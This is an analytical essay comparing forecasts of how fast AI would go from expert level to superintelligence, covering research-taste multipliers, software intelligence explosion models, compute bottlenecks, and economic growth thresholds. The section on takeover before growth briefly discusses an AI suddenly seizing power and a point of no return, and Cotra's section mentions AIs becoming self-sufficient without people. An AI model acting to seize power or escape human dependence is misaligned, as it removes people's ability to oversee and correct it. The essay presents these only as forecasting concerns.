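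For the multipliers above the SAR, the authors assume that research taste can keep improving far beyond the best humans. They argue that human ability shows no sign of levelling off at the top, so the best person alive is unlikely to be at the limit. A thousand or a million Earths, they speculate, would produce someone with about ten times the research taste of today's best, which corresponds loosely to a SIAR. They also acknowledge that the whole method has a problem, because AI may eventually make discoveries that people never could, and the human-only time would then be infinite. They have no settled way to handle this, and think their upper figure of a million years is probably too high.

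Assuming an SC in March 2027, the median forecast for ASI was April 2028, with an 80% range from June 2027 to after 2100. The medians of the three steps add up to nine months. The forecast total is longer because any step could take far longer than its median, while none can take less than zero time. In the AI 2027 scenario, ASI arrives in December 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the story's milestones, but otherwise mainly explained the team's reasoning. The scenario's nine months and the forecast's roughly one year are therefore both judgements by the same people, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

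Professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch expected slower progress. Four of them gave a median of 0.55 years from SC to SAR. Three gave one year from SAR to SIAR and thought people alone would need 11.5 years. For the same step, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave 0.3 years with AI and 19 years for people alone, so the FutureSearch forecasters must have expected AI to speed up research much less.

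### The newer model and its odds

The December 2025 model simulates an AI project whose computing power and human workforce grow, and in which AI takes over coding and then research taste. It doesn't use separate estimates of how long humans alone would take for each step. Automated coding lets the project carry out experiments faster until it runs short of compute. After that, the project speeds up mainly by getting more out of each experiment, so research taste strongly affects the result.

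The fastest takeoffs usually involve what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity, in which each doubling of AI's speed-up to research takes less time than the one before, even without more compute or better coding. Better taste improves the software, which in turn improves the AI's taste, but new ideas also become harder to find, which slows the doublings. In the 2025 forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the new model, taste alone would make each doubling take 1.2 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take about 3 months at the old ratio and 26 months at the new one.

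Most of the change comes from a new estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. The 2025 forecast inferred this rate from a guess about the step from SC to SAR, while the new model bases it on how fast AI has moved through the human range on various other measures. The estimate is still very uncertain. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they do so at least as sharply as in the old forecast. Growing compute and better coding also shorten takeoff in the new model, so its durations differ less from the old ones than one would expect from the 3 and 26 months.

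With Lifland's inputs, the model gives the following chances for the time from AC to ASI. The last column shows his own estimates after adjusting the model's.

| Time from AC to ASI | Model | Lifland's view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

The larger adjustment moves the median from more than three years to less than three. Lifland made it mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Even if software alone didn't get AI to superintelligence, he expected these effects to make up much of the difference within three years. He also thought a project with vast amounts of AI labour would switch to research that needs less compute. He saw possible unknown mistakes in the model as a reason to expect a slower takeoff, but found the reasons for a faster one stronger. The 60% forecast therefore includes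 17 percentage points that come from outside the model.

Kokotajlo likewise moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He trusted the model less for takeoff than for the arrival of AC, and expected that over the next year, disputes about how to model takeoff would matter more than new data. He also doubted the pattern in the simulations that an early AC tends to go with a fast takeoff. He suggested that a late AC might lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because so much computing power would have accumulated by then.

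The project's first update of 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), mostly moved the start point. Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about 1.5 years earlier, so the interval between each forecaster's AC and TED-AI medians hardly changed.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the takeoff model. The earlier version let a project benefit from better algorithms without first spending time training a new AI with them. Adding that training time made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste, and raised the ratio between the top and median researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4. Both changes favour a faster takeoff. The higher ratio leaves the SIAR bar the same in SDs, but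 it makes an AI at that bar more useful, with about 16 times the top researcher's taste instead of 14. The 30% and 60% predate all these revisions, some of which speed takeoff up while others slow it down. The project's forecasts now also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown that governments might impose.

Brendan Halstead, a new forecaster on the team, adjusted the time from AC to TED-AI instead of ASI. He gave each simulation a maximum length, drawn with equal chances from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, to allow for automated chip production. He also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum length of six months to allow for unknown delays. His maximums apply to reaching expert level, so they would be too strict for reaching superintelligence.

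The start point has become easier to observe. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's median estimates that AI was making coding at AI companies about twice as fast in mid-2026 and that AC corresponds to a speedup of about 20 times. The endpoint has no such indicator, and no existing test could show whether a system was 7 SD or 15 SD above the median. The project calculates its general milestones only roughly, from ability at AI research.

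### Superintelligence as more than an organisation

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares superintelligence with organisations instead of individuals. It starts the transition at a lower level than Davidson does, at AI that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and adds that the first such AI will already be superhuman at many of them. Its ASI "exceeds the performance of large human-expert collectives on virtually all tasks" and domains of human activity. The paper defines a collective's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from all of humanity could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or through a team of the ideal size.

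They chose such a high bar partly to avoid separating individuals from groups, since one ASI might consist of millions of instances working in parallel. An AI that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks, such as a TED-AI, falls between their AGI and their ASI. They don't name this level, because they see intelligence as a continuum and need only a clear difference between the start and end of the transition.

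A standard based on human performance rises as people acquire better tools. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI of their own and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues prevent this by fixing the group and its technology. Their ASI has to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend 10 years on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010, and it has to finish at least about 10 times faster. For a group of 20,000, that means beating the results of 200,000 person-years of expert work within about one year. Bostrom fixed his human baseline at 2014 for a similar reason, although his "strong superintelligence" has to surpass all of humanity.

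They considered an alternative definition that needs no fixed date, in which AI is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes almost no difference to its performance. They rejected it because the bar might be much higher, particularly if people using AI could still contribute when AI is far beyond human level. They also thought it would encourage people to make the mistake of seeing humans as obsolete, when someone would still have to direct the AI towards results people find worthwhile.

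AI could pass either DeepMind's test or the AI Futures Project's while failing the other. Genewein and colleagues include large collectives of AIs among the possible routes to ASI. If enough expert-level AIs could coordinate well, they might outperform an organisation of 20,000 people without any one of them being much better than the best human. They would pass DeepMind's test but could fail the AI Futures Project's, which requires work of a quality far above the best human's. A single system that did such work slowly and at great expense might do the reverse. Which endpoint comes first depends on whether AI gains more from numbers and speed or from the quality of its thinking.

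## Measuring takeoff in effective compute and years of progress

Forethought's model, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), has no endpoint. It estimates how much AI progress could happen in one year after AI takes over AI research. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion produces at least three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it produces at least ten. A year of progress means what AI gained in a typical year from 2020 to 2024, from both better software and more compute.

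The main argument for counting this way is that nobody has to guess what an AI at a given level could do. The model treats ability as a single number and assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in recent years. Readers can compare the result with progress they have already seen. OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about three more to get to its reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden think that a jump of that size, starting from AI that matches human experts at AI research, would produce AI that is significantly superhuman in many fields. The calculation doesn't depend on this judgement, so someone who disagrees with it can still use their numbers.

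The forecast therefore can't be used to predict when superintelligence will arrive. Davidson and Houlden need a separate, very rough estimate of the distance to superintelligence to translate a million-fold rise in effective compute into research ability, or to put about a 20% chance on an explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast. The number of years of progress also depends on the baseline. If AI is already improving faster when the explosion starts, three years of progress at the 2020–2024 pace will be less than three years at the newer pace.

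### The start point and the inputs

The simulation starts with ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) introduced the term for AI that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Davidson and Houlden define it more specifically as AI that supplies 30 artificial researchers for each human researcher at an AI company, with the same average ability as the human researchers but thinking 30 times as fast. ASARA is therefore less capable than the AI Futures Project's SAR, which has to match the best researcher. It is closer to the April 2025 superhuman coder, which is better than ASARA at coding but perhaps a little worse at coming up with ideas.

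From then on, the company's compute stays fixed. Nobody pauses to understand what the AI has built, check that it is safe or assess the legal risk. The model draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
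| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A workforce that does 900 times as much thinking would speed up software progress by much less than 900 times, because researchers also need compute for experiments, and those who work in parallel get in each other's way. Davidson and Houlden estimate that 30 times as many researchers would speed up progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8 times, and that thinking 30 times as fast would speed it up by 30^0.5, or 5.5 times, which makes about 15 times in total. Survey answers from AI researchers gave 10, 21 or 28, depending on the question. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 for the initial speed-up because weaker AI systems will have found many of the easy improvements before ASARA arrives.

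The second input, r, determines whether progress then gets faster or slower. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, AI's growing contribution to research outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, so each doubling of software takes less time than the one before; if r is below 1, each takes longer.

Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and make five adjustments:

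- They double it to 2.8, because a more efficient training method can also produce a more capable AI.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and fine-tuning.
- They lower it to 3, because compute for experiments would no longer be growing.
- They lower it to 1.7, because researchers would no longer have larger and larger computers on which to find new, easy improvements.
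- They lower it to 1.2, because returns will probably have worsened by the time ASARA arrives.

The result is below their starting figure, but any of the adjustments could have been quite different. The final range runs from well below to well above 1, with about a 58% chance that progress initially accelerates. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such estimates rest on weak data and misspecified models. It describes the evidence for accelerating returns as suggestive but highly uncertain, and recommends targeted experiments.

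How much software can improve before reaching its limits is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training ASARA takes 10²⁸ operations, while a human brain uses about 10²⁴ over a lifetime of learning. That would leave roughly 4 OOMs of improvement, or 2 to 6 allowing for error, before AI learns as efficiently as people do. They then list ways to do better than the brain. People see little data for the size of their brains, spend much of their lives learning things irrelevant to their work, and have brain cells that adjust only to their immediate neighbours. Their guesses for these further gains add up to between 4 and 14 OOMs, but they cut the upper figure to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16.

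Such gains would be much larger than any researchers have measured. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 OOMs in three years, but found no examples of much bigger gains. The limit also affects the results long before AI reaches it, because r falls in equal steps in the model, from its starting value to zero at the limit. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the true path could be very different. Returns might fall sharply early on, if further progress needed enormous experiments, or they might not fall much until the last OOM.

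### Two meanings of a doubling

Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so one year of progress corresponds to one order of magnitude (OOM), and a limit 11 OOMs away is 11 years of progress away. The simulation measures software in a different unit, equivalent parallel workers. In this unit, software doubles when an improvement is as useful as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI.

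By this measure, software has been doubling much faster than training efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to 6 months to include improvements made after the main training run. They then halve it to 3 months because they think using a doubling of training efficiency to make AI more capable is worth about two doublings of the number of copies.

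They also assume that half of recent progress has come from software and half from compute. If compute is fixed, all progress has to come from software, so one year of overall progress takes two years' worth of software progress. At one doubling every three months, that is eight doublings. The same year of progress is therefore a tenfold increase in effective compute and a 256-fold increase in equivalent workers. Someone who mistook a 256-fold rise in software in the simulation for a 256-fold rise in effective compute would count 2.4 years of progress instead of one.

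The same conversion applies to the limit. At eight doublings a year, 11 years of progress is 88 doublings, whereas 11 orders of magnitude is about 36.5 ordinary doublings.

### A run with median inputs

The model calculates the length of each software doubling from the one before:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

With p at 0.3 and r at 1.2, the exponent is −0.05. Doubling AI labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.3, but improvements also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^0.25. Each doubling therefore makes progress about 3.5% faster, at least at first.

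Before ASARA, software doubles every three months. A speed-up of 8 reduces this to 11.4 days. The second doubling takes 11.0 days, the third 10.7 and the fourth 10.3. Meanwhile, r falls by 1.2/88, or about 0.014, with each doubling. It drops below 1 after 15 of them, so the sixteenth doubling is the shortest, at 8.6 days. Progress then slows down, gradually at first:

| Years of progress since ASARA | Software doublings | Months since ASARA |
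|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 24 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 32 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 40 | 15.1 |
| 6 | 48 | 26.4 |

After 12 months, AI has made about 4.4 years of progress. If the limit were 36.5 doublings away instead of 88, the same calculation would give about 3 years, so the choice of unit alone could lower the result by almost a third.

The sixth year of progress takes more than 11 months, hardly faster than before ASARA. The doublings get much longer as r approaches zero, and the tenth year of progress would take more than a million calendar years, even though the limit is 11 years of progress away. This result comes from the formula and isn't a forecast, since the company would have had plenty of time to buy more chips by then. But it shows why a limit beyond ten years of progress is not enough to make ten years of progress likely.

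### What the 60% and the 20% mean

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different inputs. These are the chances that the resulting explosion reaches each amount of progress within each period:

| Years of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 | 18% | 12% |

They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise readers to trust at most one significant figure. They still conclude that over a year, progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been, and might be more than 10 times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works, since 30 years of progress would require 30 orders of magnitude of improvement.

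The 60% depends a lot on the initial speed-up. Compute used to supply half of all progress and is now fixed, so software has to improve 6 times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one. Under Davidson and Houlden's distribution, the chance that ASARA's initial speed-up is at least 6 is about 60%. With a speed-up that large, a company could make three years of progress in one without any further acceleration, as long as progress didn't slow down much. If the speed-up were 2, the bottom of their range, overall progress would initially be no faster than before even though AI did all the research, because the faster software progress would only make up for the lack of compute growth.

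In reality, compute would probably keep growing, which would add to the progress from software. Other simplifications could make the forecast too high. AI might have to use a lot of compute to generate its own training data, which was not necessary in the past, and companies might interrupt its work.

Davidson and Houlden tried two more realistic versions. In one, the company has to train each new generation of AI from scratch. It uses some of its software improvements to shorten training runs, so progress speeds up and slows down more gradually, and the results hardly change. In the other, AI's help with research builds up over five years instead of arriving all at once. This raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 32%. They attribute the increase to the higher r and more distant limit they use in that version because it starts when software is less advanced. They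 regard both versions as consistent with their conclusion, but the second gives a noticeably different forecast.

These probabilities are not takeoff durations, because they are based on the one-year period with the most progress, which need not begin when ASARA does. Suppose the initial speed-up is only 2, r is 2.4 and the other inputs are at their medians. In the first 12 months after ASARA, AI makes about 2.3 years of progress. But progress keeps accelerating, and the 12 months that start five months after ASARA contain about nine years of progress. This run counts towards the 60%, even though AI takes nearly 13 months from ASARA to make three years of progress.

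The two measures can also differ in the other direction. With median inputs, six years of progress take more than 26 months. They would take about 16 months at the pace of the fastest year, which contains 4.4 years of progress, but progress slows down sharply. To get a duration from the model, a forecaster would have to choose a level of effective compute as the endpoint and time each run from ASARA to that level. Some runs would not reach it in any useful amount of time.

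### Aschenbrenner's decade in a year

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar claim in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that automated AI researchers could probably compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, a gain of at least five orders of magnitude.

Aschenbrenner's decade of progress is only about half as much as Davidson and Houlden's ten years in one. His decade contains only algorithmic progress, which he puts at about 0.5 OOMs a year, while their years also include compute growth and cover a full OOM each. His 5 OOMs are therefore about five years of progress in their units, between the two amounts for which they give probabilities. This conversion is approximate because he treats some gains from getting more out of existing models as extra, while they count them as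 software progress.

Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to have tens of millions of advanced chips by 2027, enough to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. When he wrote, a leading company had a few hundred. He didn't think a million times as much research effort would make progress a million times as fast, because compute for experiments would limit it. But he found it hard to believe that so many researchers couldn't use the compute at least ten times as well, and he based his forecast on that factor of ten. He chose it by judgement, without a probability distribution, but it is close to Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up of 8.

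He did describe the capabilities he expected the OOMs to bring. Five OOMs had taken AI from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He thought another jump of that size, from AI already as good as expert researchers, would produce superintelligence. He also allowed for the last 10% of a researcher's job being especially hard to automate. His best guess was that this would add a couple of years, with tenfold faster progress by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. Most of that delay would come before ASARA, so Davidson and Houlden's takeoff time wouldn't include it.

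### Whether compute would stop the explosion

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect any such explosion to be much smaller. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they accept that if software progress depended only on research effort, a self-sustaining explosion would be about as likely as not. But research also needs experimental data, and producing it takes compute. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, a company with fixed compute will soon have more researchers than it can use.

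How soon depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Davidson and Houlden set it at exactly 1. At that value, more research labour always increases the pace of progress, however little compute each researcher has. Below 1, fixed compute caps the pace. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research, so they use 0.7, an estimate for workers and machinery in US manufacturing. They conclude that with this figure the explosion would end before software had improved by one OOM, or less than one year of progress in Davidson and Houlden's units.

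If labour and compute are equally important at the start, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.7, even unlimited labour could raise total research input only about fivefold with fixed compute. After Davidson and Houlden's median adjustment for people getting in each other's way, software progress could be at most 2.6 times as fast. Overall progress would then be only about 1.3 times as fast as before, because compute growth, which had supplied half of it, would have stopped. With an elasticity of 1, the same assumptions gave Davidson and Houlden their speed-up of 15.

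Erdil and Barnett also point out that, of the fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter. They add that researchers have been automating parts of their work for decades, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and, more recently, AI coding tools, without any explosion in scientific progress. Erdil and Barnett call all this evidence low quality and can't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more in AI research, but they consider an explosion unlikely by default.

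The main reply is that AI could get more out of the same chips. Forethought points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a company could do more of them without buying more chips. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner adds that AI researchers could test ideas on a small scale and predict many results without running the experiment. He reports that colleagues at AI companies agreed that most projects could easily use 3 to 10 times less compute by avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments.

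Davidson and Houlden also question whether more compute has contributed as much to past progress as it appears. The most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which have grown along with the supply of compute. Companies therefore can't run many more of these experiments than they used to, yet software has kept improving.

But Aschenbrenner also reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury, which Aschenbrenner considers perhaps the most compelling. If more research effort would speed up progress so dramatically, one would expect the tens of thousands of academics who work on machine learning to contribute more to the leading companies' progress than they do. Academics have far less compute than those companies, and Erdil and Barnett think a shortage of compute would also hold back an AI workforce.

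The replies are good reasons to doubt that a figure from manufacturing applies to AI research, but they don't show that the right figure is 1. All of Davidson and Houlden's simulations use 1, and they account for a possible stricter limit only indirectly, through low values of the initial speed-up and r. Their 60% is therefore too high for anyone who gives Erdil and Barnett's view much weight.

### A threshold for the pace of progress

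The AI company Anthropic uses a simpler measure of acceleration. Its 2026 threshold is met if AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic said in its September 2026 system card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests, that this hadn't happened.

Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, is lower than Davidson and Houlden's three years of progress in one, and AI could meet it before automating all research. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate and software supplies half of progress, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double, which is less than ASARA's median speed-up of 8. AI that doubled the pace once and held it there would also meet the threshold, even if r were exactly 1 and no explosion followed.

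A company can try to measure how much AI is speeding up its progress while it is happening, but it can't yet measure how many years of progress a future intelligence explosion might compress into one. The difficult part is deciding how much of any speedup AI has caused, because companies also hire more researchers and buy more chips, which could speed up progress even if AI did none of the work.

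## Stopping the clock at a rate of economic or technological growth

Some forecasters judge takeoff by changes outside the AI companies, in the economy or in technology generally. Statisticians already publish figures for world output, so anyone can check whether growth has reached a threshold. Ajeya Cotra, whose work on biological anchors Davidson adapted for his training requirement, gives another reason in *Not all short timelines are created equal* (2026). She finds both "AGI" and "superintelligence" slippery, and thinks it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence is without saying what it could achieve in the real world. An economy that doubles in a year is easier to picture than an AI 15 standard deviations above the median professional.

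### Christiano's test

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the best-known economic definition in his post "Takeoff speeds". *AI takeoff*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the post to 24 February 2018. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes him as defining a slow takeoff as one with "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He similarly expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. "Complete" means that the four years must end before the single year begins. Otherwise, unless the economy had been shrinking, any four years that included a one-year doubling would also count as a four-year doubling.

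Christiano's condition concerns the order of two events and doesn't measure how long takeoff lasts. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, gives a simple example. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so that world output is what AI produces plus what people produce, and AI's output triples every year. If people produce 1 unit, the first one-year doubling starts when AI also produces 1, because the total goes from 2 to 4 over the next year. Four years earlier, AI produced 1/81 of a unit, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 in those four years, just short of a doubling. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. This takeoff counts as slow, even though AI goes from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years.

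Suppose AI's output grows 2.2-fold a year instead. The first one-year doubling starts when AI produces five times as much as people, and total output goes from 6 to 12. This takeoff also counts as slow. But a clock that starts when AI produces a tenth as much as people and stops when the one-year doubling begins shows about two years in the original example and about five in this one.

If AI's output grew tenfold each year, the economy would start its one-year doubling when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. AI would have added little growth before then, so takeoff would be fast. If AI's output less than doubled each year, world output would never double in a year, leaving no one-year doubling to compare with the four-year doubling.

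A forecaster needs the whole growth path to calculate a takeoff time in years, and Davidson's simulations nearly provide one. Five years before AI can do all cognitive tasks, the median doubling time for world output is 8.4 years. It is 2.4 years two years before that point and 0.7 years one year before. Interpolating between these figures suggests that output slightly less than doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Davidson's takeoff, which Astral Codex Ten associates with the "slow" camp, would then narrowly count as fast under Christiano's test. This result is uncertain because the margin is small and medians from different dates may not match any single run of the model.

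### The 30% threshold

Economists and AI researchers who debate "explosive growth" usually mean that gross world product (GWP) grows by more than 30% a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) uses this threshold without deriving it. The figure probably comes from multiplying the recent growth rate of world output, about 3% a year, by ten. Cotra had defined transformative AI as software that causes a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth, assuming people use it wherever it would be profitable. Kokotajlo quotes this definition in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) and says it seems to be the standard one.

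If output grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles in ln(2) / ln(1 + g) years. This puts the thresholds on one scale:

| Annual growth | Time to double | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | Roughly the recent pace |
| 9% | 8 years | Christiano's longer pair of doublings |
| 19% | 4 years | Christiano's main test |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Explosive growth |
| 41% | 2 years | Christiano's longer pair of doublings |
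| 100% | 1 year | Christiano's main test |

An economy that settled at 30% growth would count as explosive and would complete a four-year doubling, but it would never double in a year. The thresholds also differ in how long growth must last. A single year above 30% counts as explosive growth, while a four-year doubling requires growth to average 19% for four years.

Neither threshold gives a duration unless someone also chooses a start point. Davidson considered but rejected timing the rise from 5% to 30% growth. This would have given a duration, but one that depended heavily on how quickly businesses adopted AI.

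### Where GATE stops

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which simulates the world economy as AI takes over more of its work. As in Davidson's model, automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for more computing power, and the FLOP gap largely determines how fast automation proceeds.

With the default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. According to Potlogea and Ho, growth passes the 30% threshold at roughly 50% to 70% automation. They were surprised that growth rose so much before full automation.

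They also tried a more cautious version in which AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and so invest less in it, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to automate, and people can't move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. Growth is then 12% a year at 40% automation, and doesn't become explosive until around full automation. The same threshold can therefore be reached when around half of all tasks are automated or only when nearly all of them are, depending on the assumptions about investment and jobs.

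GATE has no headline takeoff duration. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes large gains spread over roughly a decade, but Potlogea and Ho consider the default path's 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. In its guide to the interactive version, Epoch AI says the model's predictions are conditional on its assumptions and aren't Epoch's own forecasts. It recommends the model for studying the general pattern of automation and considers the exact numbers much less reliable.

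GATE has no milestone for superintelligence either. Epoch AI defines an AI's capability in the model as the fraction of economically useful tasks it can automate, which can't go above one. An AI that can only just automate every task therefore has the same capability score as one far better than every human expert. Once the fraction reaches one, more computing power can still run more AI workers, but training a better AI doesn't automate any more tasks.

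Full automation in GATE also differs from Davidson's endpoint. Davidson counts only cognitive tasks, while GATE counts all economically useful work, without distinguishing manual tasks from cognitive ones. GATE assumes that AI without a body can replace people at any task, although in practice AI would need robots for many. GATE also counts a task as automatable once AI is capable enough to do it and calculates the number of AI workers separately, so in this respect its endpoint is closer to Davidson's AGI than to his full automation.

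Epoch AI says that GATE focuses on the period leading up to full automation and will probably predict poorly near that point and after it. Models that get growth only from adding workers, machines and computing power often predict that growth levels off after full automation. The *GATE* paper leaves open whether growth would still level off if AI also discovered new technology outside its own hardware and software.

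The developers left out such discoveries partly because including them would make growth accelerate towards infinity under many plausible settings, and the method GATE uses to choose investments can't easily handle unlimited future consumption. Leaving them out could make GATE's growth forecasts too low.

GATE also can't represent a software intelligence explosion as most people describe it, with AI improving very quickly while the rest of the economy changes little. Potlogea and Ho say that in GATE, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as over 1,000% a year. Because GATE's equations largely rule out a takeoff driven by software alone, it can't be used to test AI 2027's forecast of one.

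### Takeover before growth

In a 2020 post, Kokotajlo argues that economic growth is overrated as a measure of both when powerful AI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be. He cares most about the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to prevent a disaster caused by AI. He thinks this point could come well before or well after world economic growth accelerates, but will probably come before. If it does, output figures would give no warning, as in Davidson's example of an AI that suddenly seizes power.

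He has a rough historical precedent. In a discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he picks 1700 as the time when growth first seemed to be "blowing up", and argues that the point of no return had already passed by then. A reply compares this to US output doubling in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubling again in 7. In that case, an observer would first suspect a new era of growth at the end of the second doubling.

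Those doublings correspond to annual growth of about 5% and 10%, both well below Christiano's 19%. Watching for a smaller acceleration in economic data would therefore give an earlier warning than waiting for either of his thresholds. Even then, growth might have been unusual for two decades before most people recognised it.

Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff is the best reply to Kokotajlo. Christiano expects AI that can make the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year to arrive before AI that can double it in a year, probably by years rather than months or decades. If he is right, AI that could take over the world would usually arrive in an economy that weaker AI had already transformed.

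This reply assumes that companies deploy the weaker AI quickly and have enough time to benefit from it. Suppose growth is still 3% and the first one-year doubling begins three years from now. For a four-year doubling to come first, growth would have to average about 25% over those three years, because the four-year period would also include the past year, when growth was only 3%. If the one-year doubling were only a year away, growth in that year would have to reach about 83%. The sooner someone expects superintelligence, the harder it is for takeoff to count as slow under Christiano's test. Two forecasters could agree on how long AI takes to go from expert level to superintelligence but get different results from the test because they disagree about when that transition starts.

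Output figures can also fail to reflect the most important changes. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI makes cheaper and half on other goods, and always buy the two in the same proportions. If the first group becomes ten times cheaper, the same money buys 1.8 times as much, and if it becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the same money buys twice as much. A thousandfold difference in what technology can do would therefore change measured output by only about 10%. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that GDP may be a poor guide to when particular technologies will arrive, and mentions that measured growth could fall under full automation.

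### Years of physical technology

In an early 2026 post on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra also judges takeoff by its effects but prefers not to rely on economic output. She measures how fast physical technology improves, compared with its average pace over roughly the last 20 years. The fields covered include computer hardware, batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft.

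She asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. The question is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields would then make in each calendar year. She compares three answers:

- **Fast takeoff.** Once AI fully automates AI research, it becomes unfathomably superhuman within months. Physical technology doesn't improve much during those months. The resulting AI then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that people would have taken centuries to develop, such as molecular nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light.
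- **Slow takeoff.** AI still improves itself at an accelerating rate, but only once machines have also taken over the physical work of making chips and everything else AI needs. People would see signs of this in the physical world before AI could do all of science. The world would still become unrecognisable within a matter of years.
- **No takeoff.** AI makes research modestly faster, or merely keeps it going at the old pace when it would otherwise have slowed down. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risk of an AI catastrophe expect something like this.

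Even with the same date for AGI, the three views can imply very different dangers. If AI makes centuries of progress in a few months, a country with a six-month lead in AI might gain weapons centuries ahead of those its rivals have. The same lead would put the country's technology only about six months ahead if AI just maintains the old pace of progress.

Cotra's measure is a rate, and she doesn't choose a value at which takeoff ends. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, she said there was a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 would differ from today's as much as today's differs from the hunter-gatherer era, which she compared to 10,000 years of progress in 25. That averages 400 years of progress per calendar year, but the average could come from decades of rapid change or from one extraordinary year, so it doesn't imply a takeoff time. *Self-sufficient AI* describes a definite event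 that could serve as an endpoint, the moment when a population of AIs could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people. She thinks this is plausible within 5 to 10 years.

A year of progress in physical technology also differs from Davidson and Houlden's year of AI progress. On the fast view, AI could make ten years of AI progress in a few months while batteries and spacecraft stayed about the same. GATE doesn't help convert between the two because computer hardware is the only physical technology whose progress it models.

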